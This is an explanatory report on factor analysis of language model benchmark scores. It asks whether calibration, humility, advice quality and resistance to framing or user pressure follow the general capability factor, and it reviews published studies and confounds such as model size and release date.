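# Whether calibration, humility, advice quality and resistance to framing follow the general capability factor of language models

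## How a factor loading is computed and what it can show

Researchers compare large language models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking rule. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and published analyses have found that one statistical dimension, the general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models that are shared across benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks behind that finding test abilities such as mathematics, reading comprehension and factual knowledge.

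Judgment seems at first to be distinct from general capability, because a model can solve hard problems and still give wrong answers with high confidence, or drop a right answer when a user objects. This report considers four kinds of judgment-related measure. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given at 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. Humility is the readiness to admit ignorance and to give way to better evidence. Advice quality is how well a model's recommendations serve a person with a practical problem. Resistance to framing and to user pressure means keeping the same answer when only the wording changes, or when the user hints at a preferred answer.

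These measures might follow the general factor, form a dimension of their own, or do neither. The answer depends on correlations, which researchers usually study with factor analysis, a method psychologists devised for human test scores.

### From scores to correlations

Computing a factor loading starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. Because benchmarks have different scales, the analyst first standardises each column by subtracting the column's average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. Each column then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

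The correlation between two columns is the average, over all the models, of the product of each model's two standardised scores. It lies between -1 and 1. It is 1 if every model has the same standardised score on both benchmarks, 0 if the two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and negative if models that score high on one benchmark tend to score low on the other.

Doing this for every pair of columns gives a square table, the correlation matrix. For ability benchmarks, nearly all of its entries tend to be positive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between benchmarks in two earlier studies of language models. A single common factor would produce an all-positive matrix, but other arrangements can too.

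### The one-factor model

The model itself is one line:

score = loading × factor + remainder

Each language model has one position on the factor, and each benchmark has one loading. The remainder is everything unrelated to the factor that affects the benchmark's scores, including measurement error. The method depends on two assumptions, listed in the manual for the statistics software SAS: the remainders do not correlate with the factor or with one another.

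It follows that the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. For two standardised benchmarks with loadings *a* and *b*, the correlation is the average, across models, of one score multiplied by the other. That product has four terms. Three of them contain a remainder and average out to zero. The fourth is *a* × *b* × factor², which averages *a* × *b* because the factor has a variance of 1.

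Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a chapter from the psychologist William Revelle's textbook, gives an example of six measures with loadings from 0.9 to 0.4. The first two measures correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the last two at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. All the correlations are positive.

In practice the analyst has to apply the rule in reverse, to get the loadings from the correlations. With three measures, the square of the first loading equals the product of the first measure's two correlations divided by the correlation between the other two. For Revelle's first three measures that is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the first loading is 0.9. With more than three measures there are more correlations than loadings, so there may be no exact solution, and software finds the loadings that reproduce the correlations with the smallest errors.

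Squaring a loading gives the share of a measure's variance that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means 81% and a loading of 0.4 means 16%. Loadings are estimates with a margin of error, and SAS warns against confusing a loading that differs reliably from zero with a large one. If the plausible range for a loading is 0.1 to 0.3, the measure is related to the factor, but the factor explains at most 9% of the measure's variance.

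### Principal components are not factors

Many analyses of language models instead use principal component analysis, which is easily confused with factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and the first component has the largest possible variance, given a fixed overall size for the weights. The method summarizes the scores without separating out the variance unique to each benchmark. According to Kearns, principal component analysis read as a factor model has an error term of zero, so it treats all variance as shared.

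The consequence shows up when both methods go to work on Revelle's six measures:

| Measure | Loading used to build the data | First principal component | One-factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

On these artificial data, which have no sampling noise, factor analysis recovers the loadings exactly. The first principal component orders the loadings correctly but gives the weakest measure 0.50 instead of the true 0.40. The error comes from the diagonal of the correlation matrix, where each measure's correlation with itself is 1. Principal component analysis fits those 1s along with the other correlations. Principal axis factoring, the factor method in the chapter, replaces each 1 with an estimate of the variance that measure shares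 with the others. It then computes loadings, uses them to improve the estimates, and repeats these two steps until the values stop changing.

Principal component analysis and factor analysis give similar results for ability benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 or 0.9. Judgment-related measures may well load weakly, and the first principal component exaggerates weak loadings. Maimon and colleagues chose principal axis factoring because a single benchmark with large unique variance can dominate a principal component.

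Because a component is a sum of observed scores, we can calculate a model's position on it exactly, but we can only estimate the model's position on a common factor, however complete the data. In the six-measure example, the estimates correlate at 0.94 with the factor itself. A "capability score" may be either a component score or an estimate of a common factor.

### Two judgment measures and three ability tests

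Suppose three ability tests correlate at 0.80 with one another. By the rule above, each loads √0.80 = 0.89 on the general factor. Suppose also that two judgment measures, such as calibration and resistance to user pressure, each correlate at 0.27 with every ability test, where higher scores are better on both measures. A loading of 0.30 for each judgment measure accounts for these correlations, because 0.89 × 0.30 = 0.27.

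If the two judgment measures have only the general factor in common, the correlation between them should be the product of their loadings, 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The residual correlation is the observed correlation minus 0.09. If the residual is zero, there is no second dimension. An observed correlation of 0.50, for example, leaves a residual of 0.41, which points to a second dimension that the judgment measures share and the ability tests do not.

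The loadings are 0.30 in both cases, so the general factor explains only 9% of the measure's variance. The rest could come from a shared trait, a quirk of that one test, or noise, which also lowers loadings. A low loading on the general factor is therefore, by itself, no evidence that judgment is a separate dimension.

The same arithmetic covers the other possibilities:

| Loading of each judgment measure | Correlation predicted by the general factor | Observed correlation | Residual | What it suggests |
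|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | Both follow the general factor |
| -0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | Both follow it, in reverse |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | A separate dimension |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | Each goes its own way |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 | The general factor, and a smaller dimension besides |

People misread the row with -0.80, which shows a strong loading despite the negative sign. A model's position on the general factor would still predict its judgment score well, with higher positions predicting lower scores. If resistance to user pressure loaded at -0.80, more capable models would give way more, which would be bad news but would not make resistance independent of capability. Two measures that both load at -0.80 also correlate positively with each other, at 0.64, even when there is no second factor.

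The sign of a loading also depends on the direction of scoring. Lower calibration error is better, so a loading of -0.80 for calibration error would mean that more capable models tend to be better calibrated. Anyone comparing loadings across studies has to check the direction of scoring first.

The last row shows a mixed outcome, in which a measure loads heavily on the general factor but also correlates with related measures in ways the factor doesn't explain.

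A measure's loading depends on which measures define the general factor. In the example, the three ability tests define it, and the judgment measures are added afterwards. If an analyst fits a single factor to all five measures, with a correlation of 0.50 between the two judgment measures, the best-fitting loading for each of those two rises from 0.30 to 0.36, because the factor shifts a little towards judgment to explain part of their correlation. Principal component analysis inflates the loadings more: the first component gives each judgment measure a loading of 0.51, and the apparent residual falls from 0.41 to 0.24. An analyst could conclude from the 0.51 that judgment moderately follows capability, when much of that loading comes from the correlation between the two judgment measures.

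A residual of 0.41 also does not yet prove that there is a trait called judgment, because two measures that share questions or an automatic grader will have correlated residuals for that reason alone. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested six possible structures on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and found correlations between individual questions that none of the six could explain. Kearns describes the standard that psychologists apply here, which is that measures of one trait should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with measures of other traits. For judgment, this means that calibration and resistance to pressure should correlate even when their tests use different questions, formats and graders.

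### How many factors?

Some residual correlation always remains with real data, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding factors. The usual rules use eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is the variance that one principal component accounts for, when each measure has a variance of 1. Revelle's six measures have eigenvalues of 3.16, 0.82, 0.72, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.26, which add up to 6 apart from rounding. The first is much larger than the rest, as expected with a single factor.

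The Kaiser rule, an old rule of thumb, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1, because a factor should account for more variance than a single measure does. But chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1, since unrelated measures correlate a little by accident in a limited sample. The psychologists Preacher and MacCallum warn that the popular combination of principal components, the Kaiser rule and a routine rotation can seriously damage the results. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule together with a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance, and arrived at eight factors for their 44 tasks. They do not claim that eight is the one correct number. That caution is sensible because the largest eigenvalue in a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns should be around 3.

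Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, is a method for choosing how many factors to keep. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real table and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then averages the largest eigenvalues across the random tables, then the second largest, and so on, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue in the real data is larger than the random average of the same rank. Some stricter versions require it to exceed the same-ranked eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables. In simulations where the true number of factors is known, parallel analysis does much better than the Kaiser rule, which tends to keep too many factors.

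In the five-measure example, the second eigenvalue is 0.91 if the judgment measures correlate at 0.09 and 1.19 if they correlate at 0.50. At 1.19, the second factor passes the Kaiser rule. Whether it also passes parallel analysis depends on the number of models. With several hundred models, random data give a second eigenvalue not far above 1, so 1.19 is convincing. With thirty, random data give a value of about 1.19.

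### Omega hierarchical

Once there are several factors, one may want a single number for how far the general one dominates. Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005), in *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, split each score into four parts: a general factor common to all the measures, group factors common to some of them, a specific part belonging to one measure, and random error. Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in the *total* score that the general factor accounts for:

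ω<sub>h</sub> = (sum of the general-factor loadings)² / variance of the total score

For Revelle's six measures, the loadings add up to 3.9 and the variance of the total is 18.5, so omega hierarchical is 3.9² / 18.5 = 0.82. If someone ranked by the average of those six measures, 82% of the variance in that average would come from the general factor.

Reliability is a different quantity because it also counts the group factors. Zinbarg and colleagues point out that a total score can be highly reliable with an omega hierarchical of zero. For example, a set of tests could consist of two blocks, each consistent within itself and unrelated to the other. The total score would be much the same on a second testing, but no factor would be common to both blocks.

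High values also need careful interpretation, because a large collection of benchmarks can have a high omega hierarchical even when a few of the benchmarks share a real judgment dimension. In the example with two judgment measures, omega hierarchical is 0.82 when there is no second dimension and 0.77 when there is one with a residual of 0.41. The difference is small because the three ability tests dominate the total.

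R Documentation's *Calculate McDonald's omega estimates of general and total factor saturation*, the manual page for a widely used program, adds that one should look at the pattern of loadings before trusting the coefficient, since large loadings on only a few measures suggest that there is no general factor. By default, the program also reverses any measure that loads negatively, and reversing measures arbitrarily can overstate the general factor. For judgment-related measures, researchers should choose the direction of scoring based on what each measure means, before they see the loadings.

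### One table, several descriptions

After extracting two or more factors, analysts usually rotate them, re-expressing the same solution along different axes so that each factor corresponds to a recognisable group of measures. Rotation changes the loadings but not how well the solution fits the data. According to SAS, no rotation is statistically better than another, and a conclusion that holds under only one of them is invalid.

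In the example with a correlation of 0.50, two different descriptions reproduce exactly the same correlations. One has a general factor, on which the judgment measures load at 0.30, and a second factor for judgment alone. The other has an ability factor and a judgment factor that correlate at 0.43, each with high loadings only on its own measures. A reader could conclude from the first that judgment partly belongs to general capability, and from the second that it is separate. Some rotations also spread a general factor over several narrower ones, so its absence from a list of rotated factors is not evidence that it is missing from the data.

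A researcher with a definite hypothesis can avoid some of this by stating the structure in advance, which makes the analysis confirmatory instead of exploratory. The natural candidate is what Hardy and colleagues call a bifactor model, in which every measure loads on the general factor and only the judgment measures also load on a second factor, uncorrelated with the general one. The researcher then tests whether the second factor improves the fit, ideally on data that weren't used to fit the model. Doing this properly takes at least three judgment measures, the minimum Zinbarg and colleagues require for any group factor unless the analyst adds further assumptions. With only two, the residual of 0.41 could come from two loadings of 0.64 on the judgment factor or from one of 0.82 and one of 0.50, and no calculation could determine which.

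## Factor analyses that find a strong general factor

Seven analyses from 2023 to 2026 apply these methods to real tables of benchmark scores. All find that a few dimensions account for most of the differences between language models, but the number of dimensions ranges from one to eight. Estimates of the variance explained by a single dominant dimension range from about half to 90%.

### Two early studies

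Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of tests. The models are from the GPT-3 generation, so the results are dated. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when it should be about 0.95 or higher.

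Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic", but the three factors they found were correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Under the three-measure rule from the previous section, these correlations give loadings on a general factor of 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The loadings are very rough because the study covered only 29 models, but they show that the same data can contain both three factors and a general factor above them.

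Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The published version uses scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models. They started with 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on one another, and cut the list to 591, partly by comparing their names. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

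In Ilić and Gignac's study, all 66 correlations between the 12 tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with an average of 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. The model they had planned, with four abilities under a general factor, produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fit poorly. A two-factor model also fit poorly, and its factors correlated at 0.78. They settled on a bifactor model, which adds to the general factor a second factor for the knowledge and reading tests and additional correlations within three pairs of tests. The general factor's loadings average 0.81, it accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and omega hierarchical is 0.94. Ilić and Gignac chose this model after seeing the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

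### Results from 2025 and 2026

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied principal axis factoring to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests and ranks models. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance. The loadings range from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The benchmarks for coding, long documents, instruction following and multi-step computer tasks have loadings between these two.

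The highest share of variance explained by a first component, 90%, comes from a much smaller table. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 246 of the 546 cells have a score (45%, although Krakauer gives 42%). Principal component analysis needs complete rows, so he ran it on small blocks of the table. The 90% figure is for the main block, which has five benchmarks and 19 models.

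Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is at the other end. This post, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a first component that explains about half the variance in the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, gives positive weights to benchmarks where a model operates software and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

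Component weights need to be converted to loadings before these studies can be compared. The squared weights of a component add up to 1, so each weight has to be smaller when there are more benchmarks. Epoch AI's weights of 0.19 to 0.30 for the main benchmarks on its first component therefore look low next to Haznitrama and colleagues' loadings. With standardised scores, the loading is the weight multiplied by the square root of the component's eigenvalue. Krakauer's five weights are 0.44 to 0.46 and his eigenvalue is 4.50, so his loadings are 0.93 to 0.98.

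### Why the share runs from about half to 90%

| Study | Language models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components, gaps filled in | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 9 | 6 | Principal components | 62% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% |
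| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

The gap between 66% and 75% comes mostly from method. Haznitrama and colleagues' loadings imply an average correlation of 0.75 between benchmarks, almost the same as the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac observed. But Ilić and Gignac's model assigns part of the shared variance to the second factor and the three special pairs, whereas a single-factor model assigns all of it to one factor. A principal component analysis of Ilić and Gignac's table would have attributed at least 75% of the variance to the first component.

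Krakauer's 90% and 62% both come from principal components, so a difference in method can't explain the drop. The second analysis adds one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. HumanEval, a coding test, correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro and falls in weight on the first component from 0.45 to 0.20. The sample also shrinks from 19 models to nine, so some of the drop may be due to which models happened to have all six scores.

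Using similar tests raises the share of variance that the general factor explains. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests are parts of MMLU, and the three composites for general knowledge correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are nearly the same test. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. They acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor. They also attribute its strength to the tests' high reliability (a median of 0.97), which means that noise hardly weakens the correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Epoch AI's collection is much more varied and includes video comprehension, operating a computer and a factory-building game.

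The strength of the general factor also depends on the range of models tested. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.90 because 90% of the variance on each comes from the general factor. If an analyst keeps only models of similar strength, so that the variance from the general factor falls to a third while the remainder stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, even though the tests are unchanged. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 in 2023 to the first reasoning models, and when he removes the linear trend in release date from the scores, the first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%.

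Krakauer also splits the models by period and finds that the first component's share of the variance falls from about 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers taking different technical routes, but each group has only seven models, so the difference could easily be due to which models are in each group. Both shares are higher than chance would usually produce, since only one in twenty random tables with seven rows and five columns has a first component above 58%.

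The studies also handle missing scores differently. Krakauer discards incomplete rows, which leaves mainly models from the years when developers reported all the benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each missing score from the five most similar models. These estimates reflect what similar models have in common and little that is specific to the benchmark, so they should, if anything, raise the first component's share. Epoch AI's low figure is therefore more likely to come from the variety of benchmarks than from the estimated scores.

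### One factor or several

Studies disagree about the number of factors partly because they use different rules to choose it. Parallel analysis indicated one factor in the studies by Haznitrama and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac, and in all seven of the blocks Krakauer tested. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and kept eight factors.

Parallel analysis can miss further factors when the first is very strong. In Krakauer's table of five benchmarks, the eigenvalues must add up to 5 and the first is 4.50, which leaves 0.50 for the other four together. A second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.48 to pass, so none could have passed, whatever structure remained in the data. Ilić and Gignac's table shows the same problem, because parallel analysis found one factor there but one factor failed to reproduce the correlations.

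Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, and the average was -0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which progress on one ability comes at the expense of another, but the negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. With nearly equal weights on five benchmarks, removing the component forces each model's five residuals to add up to about zero, so a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. If the residuals also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about -0.25. Two residual correlations were clearly positive, at 0.59 between advanced mathematics and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school arithmetic and coding. These are more interesting because they may reflect real groupings, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

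Factors can correlate with one another only if the analyst allows it. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, and they did. Maimon and colleagues required their eight to be uncorrelated, so they assumed that the eight "skills" are independent rather than finding it. They did show that the factors are stable. When they removed a random 30% of the models, every factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction. But this stability doesn't rule out a general factor, because rotating the factors during the analysis can hide one.

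Hardy and colleagues compared the rival structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They measured how badly each structure reproduces the correlations (RMSEA, where 0 is perfect) and how well it predicts held-out answers. The table reports prediction as AUC, the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

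| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-back answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor above six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

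A single factor is a decent approximation, but adding benchmark factors improves both the fit and the predictions. The most flexible structure has the best fit and nearly the worst predictions, which suggests that it has fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure, the same type that Ilić and Gignac chose. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again, the flexible ones could still fit well. Extra factors can therefore improve the fit even when the grouping behind them is meaningless, so anyone who adds a "judgment factor" and reports a better fit should run the same check.

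### What went into the tables

| Study | Main contents | Nearest thing to a judgment measure |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 tasks: reading, summarising, knowledge, mathematics, logic, classifying texts, next-word prediction | TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), BBQ (social bias) |
| Ilić and Gignac | Nine parts of MMLU (mathematics, history, law and ethics, health, miscellaneous knowledge), GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | Exam questions on business ethics |
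| Haznitrama and colleagues | GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AA-LCR, AIME 2025, IFBench, Terminal-Bench, MMLU-Pro, τ-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam | IFBench (following instructions) |
| Krakauer | MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond; also MMLU-Pro in the block of six | None |
| Epoch AI | Largest weights: GPQA Diamond, Aider Polyglot, OTIS Mock AIME, LiveBench, SimpleBench, Balrog | None |
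| Maimon and colleagues | 44 tasks: classifying texts, drawing inferences, reading, summarising, specialist knowledge, mathematics | TruthfulQA, BBQ, CivilComments (toxic comments) |
| Hardy and colleagues | IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro | IFEval (following instructions) |

None of the benchmarks behind these results measures calibration, humility, advice quality, or resistance to framing or user pressure, so the results don't show whether judgment follows the general factor.

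TruthfulQA and BBQ come close to testing resistance to framing, but neither puts the same question in two wordings and compares the answers, as a framing test must. Burnell and colleagues suggest that both tasks require a model to work out an answer instead of relying on a tempting stored one. In their analysis, the tasks load on the reasoning factor at 1.03 and 1.01. Loadings above 1 are possible when factors correlate, but Ilić and Gignac took a loading of 1.07 as a sign that their own two-factor solution was unstable. In Maimon and colleagues' table, by contrast, a version of TruthfulQA with free-text answers is grouped with instruction following, and the task is among those that add the most information beyond the others.

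Maimon and colleagues report a factor called "Social & ethical judgment", but the name overstates what the factor measures. Language models proposed the factor names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. The highest loadings on this factor are 0.38 for CivilComments, a test of whether a model can identify toxic comments, and 0.33 for MMLU. The factor therefore explains at most 14% of the variance of any task that loads positively on it.

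Instruction following is closer to a propensity than the other abilities are, and it shows that a measure can follow the general factor while part of it varies independently. IFBench loads at 0.86 on Haznitrama and colleagues' single factor. Hardy and colleagues separated the general factor from what is specific to IFEval, a similar benchmark. They found that the specific part depends heavily on how developers tune a model after its initial training, with no significant effect of model size. Judgment-related measures might behave the same way, but an instruction-following test cannot establish that.

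A strong general factor also doesn't determine how a new measure would load on it. Even if five benchmarks correlate almost perfectly with one another, a sixth could have almost any correlation with them. For example, Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a visual pattern-completion test that psychologists use to measure reasoning, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. They tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher.

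## What the general factor may stand for: ability, model size, release date or developer effort

Factor analysis shows how strongly benchmark scores move together, but not why. The general factor could be a real ability that helps with every task. It could also mostly reflect model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything, or release date, because newer models do too. Or it could reflect developers working to raise all the scores at once. So if calibration loaded at 0.7 on the general factor, more capable models would tend to be better calibrated, but we could not tell whether making a model more capable would improve its calibration.

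### Model size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis wrongly treats size as an ability. His data are the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems that includes spotting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. The models range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. In an ordinary analysis with five factors, one factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. The logarithm of parameter count explains 47% of the differences between models on this factor, although the analysis used only the task scores.

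Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two layers:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

task score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

Each of the five capabilities has its own weight for size. Kearns also transforms the task scores first, stretching both ends of the scale. This compensates for the fact that scores cannot go above 100% and rarely fall far below random guessing, so the same gain in ability changes a score less near those limits.

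In this model, no single factor dominates any longer, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the single factor was "illusory", a proxy for the size of the language models.

But Kearns's own comparisons point to the transformation as the cause. When he transforms the scores and leaves size out, the result is almost the same, with the three largest factors accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) first attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to the correction for size, but later called that reading mistaken. The break-up is also weak evidence against a general factor, because Kearns allows his five factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them.

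The fit statistics also don't show whether the general factor contains anything besides model size. With transformed scores, adding size slightly worsens the fit as measured by RMSEA, which rises from 0.062 to 0.068. But it improves the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). That improvement means only that size helps to predict scores.

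A more direct test is to remove the effect of model size from the scores and see whether they still correlate. Kearns does this in a preliminary step by fitting a curve of score against size for each task and keeping the residuals. Size explains 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Removing it lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. If the general factor were only parameter count, the correlations should have fallen to about zero. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect scale in a broader sense, because models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of data.

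Kearns's prediction test points the same way. He hides one task, estimates each model's capabilities from the other 18, learns how they relate to the hidden task from the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicts the top 20%. The average squared errors over the 19 tasks are:

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
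| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beats principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task, Temporal Sequences. A model's scores on other tasks predict its score on a new one far better than its size does (last row), so size looks like only a partial cause of the general factor. Kearns notes that his data cannot establish causes.

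### Release date

Developers of the most advanced models mostly keep parameter counts secret, but release dates are public. Krakauer tested whether the general factor is just the tendency of later models to be better. For each of his five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line of score against release date. The lines rise by 9 (MMLU) to 34 (MATH) percentage points a year and explain 47% to 72% of the variance. He then repeated the principal component analysis on the residuals, which measure how far each model's score is above or below the line.

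All ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive, with an average of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 for the raw scores, but that figure comes from a set of eight benchmarks. The first eigenvalue implies a raw average of about 0.87 for these five, so the fall is somewhat larger than he reports. The first component's share of the variance drops from 90% to 77%, but the component still passes parallel analysis easily. With four benchmarks and 22 models, the share drops from 93% to 81%.

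Models released at about the same time can differ widely in general capability. On Krakauer's scale, which runs from 0 for the weakest of his 19 models to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scores 58 and Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0, although GPT-4 came out four months earlier. Such differences account for some of the correlation between benchmarks that remains after the trend over time is removed.

Krakauer's sample is small and mostly old. Zhu ran a similar test on a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice). Release date explains about half of the variance in scores on the first factor. Removing the date trend lowers that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from -5 to 33 points, so the data are compatible with no drop.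 When each model is counted once, the share starts at 90.2% and drops by 24 points. Parallel analysis keeps a single factor before and after the adjustment.

For 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), Zhu removed the effect of release date alone, then the effects of date and compute together. The first factor's share fell by 16.5 points when only date was removed, but by only 9.3 when both were. Removing two predictors can't take less variance out of the scores than removing one, so the second drop is probably smaller because the share is unstable in a sample of 58.

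In both studies, a general factor remains after the correction for release date. The part that the correction removes is harder to interpret, because later models have newer data, better algorithms and more thorough post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. As Zhu points out, the date trend therefore includes real progress. If reasoning ability had improved steadily since 2023, the correction would remove much of the variation in that ability.

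### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI asks why models improve on so many benchmarks at once, and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers improve each one separately because customers want them all.

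The one-factor model doesn't specify what the factor is. It could be an underlying ability or the effort and money behind a model, and benchmark scores would look much the same either way. In the second case, a well-funded developer improves coding, mathematics and reading separately, and a poorly funded one improves each of them less, so the three scores correlate across models. If effort has loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on two benchmarks, their scores correlate at 0.72, exactly as they would if the factor were an ability with the same loadings. More models or better benchmarks would give a more precise estimate of that correlation but wouldn't show whether ability or effort produced it.

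Psychologists have a third explanation for the same pattern in human test scores. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes work by van der Maas and colleagues showing that a general factor can emerge without a common cause, from a dense network of abilities that support one another. Something similar could happen in language models if, for example, better reading made mathematics problems easier to learn from.

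Epoch AI finds a hint of the contingent world in its second principal component, which it calls "Claudiness". This component contrasts software tasks with vision and advanced mathematics, and Claude models score highest on it. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and that this work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability were behind all the scores, the work should have made the models exceptional at mathematics too.

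Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, and there are three further reasons for caution. Every weight on the first component is positive and the second component has to be uncorrelated with the first, so some of the second's weights must be negative whatever the data. The second component also reflects relative strengths, so a model can score high on it and still be good at mathematics. Finally, Epoch AI fills in a model's missing scores from the most similar models. For a Claude model, these may well be other Claude models, which could make the family pattern look stronger than it is.

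Other second components also reflect what the table includes. In *BenchScope* (2026), an analysis of how many independent signals benchmarks provide, the second component of a coding benchmark separates code-specialised models from general-purpose ones. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. When its table includes several harnesses (the software through which a model uses those tools), the second dimension mostly reflects which harness was used.

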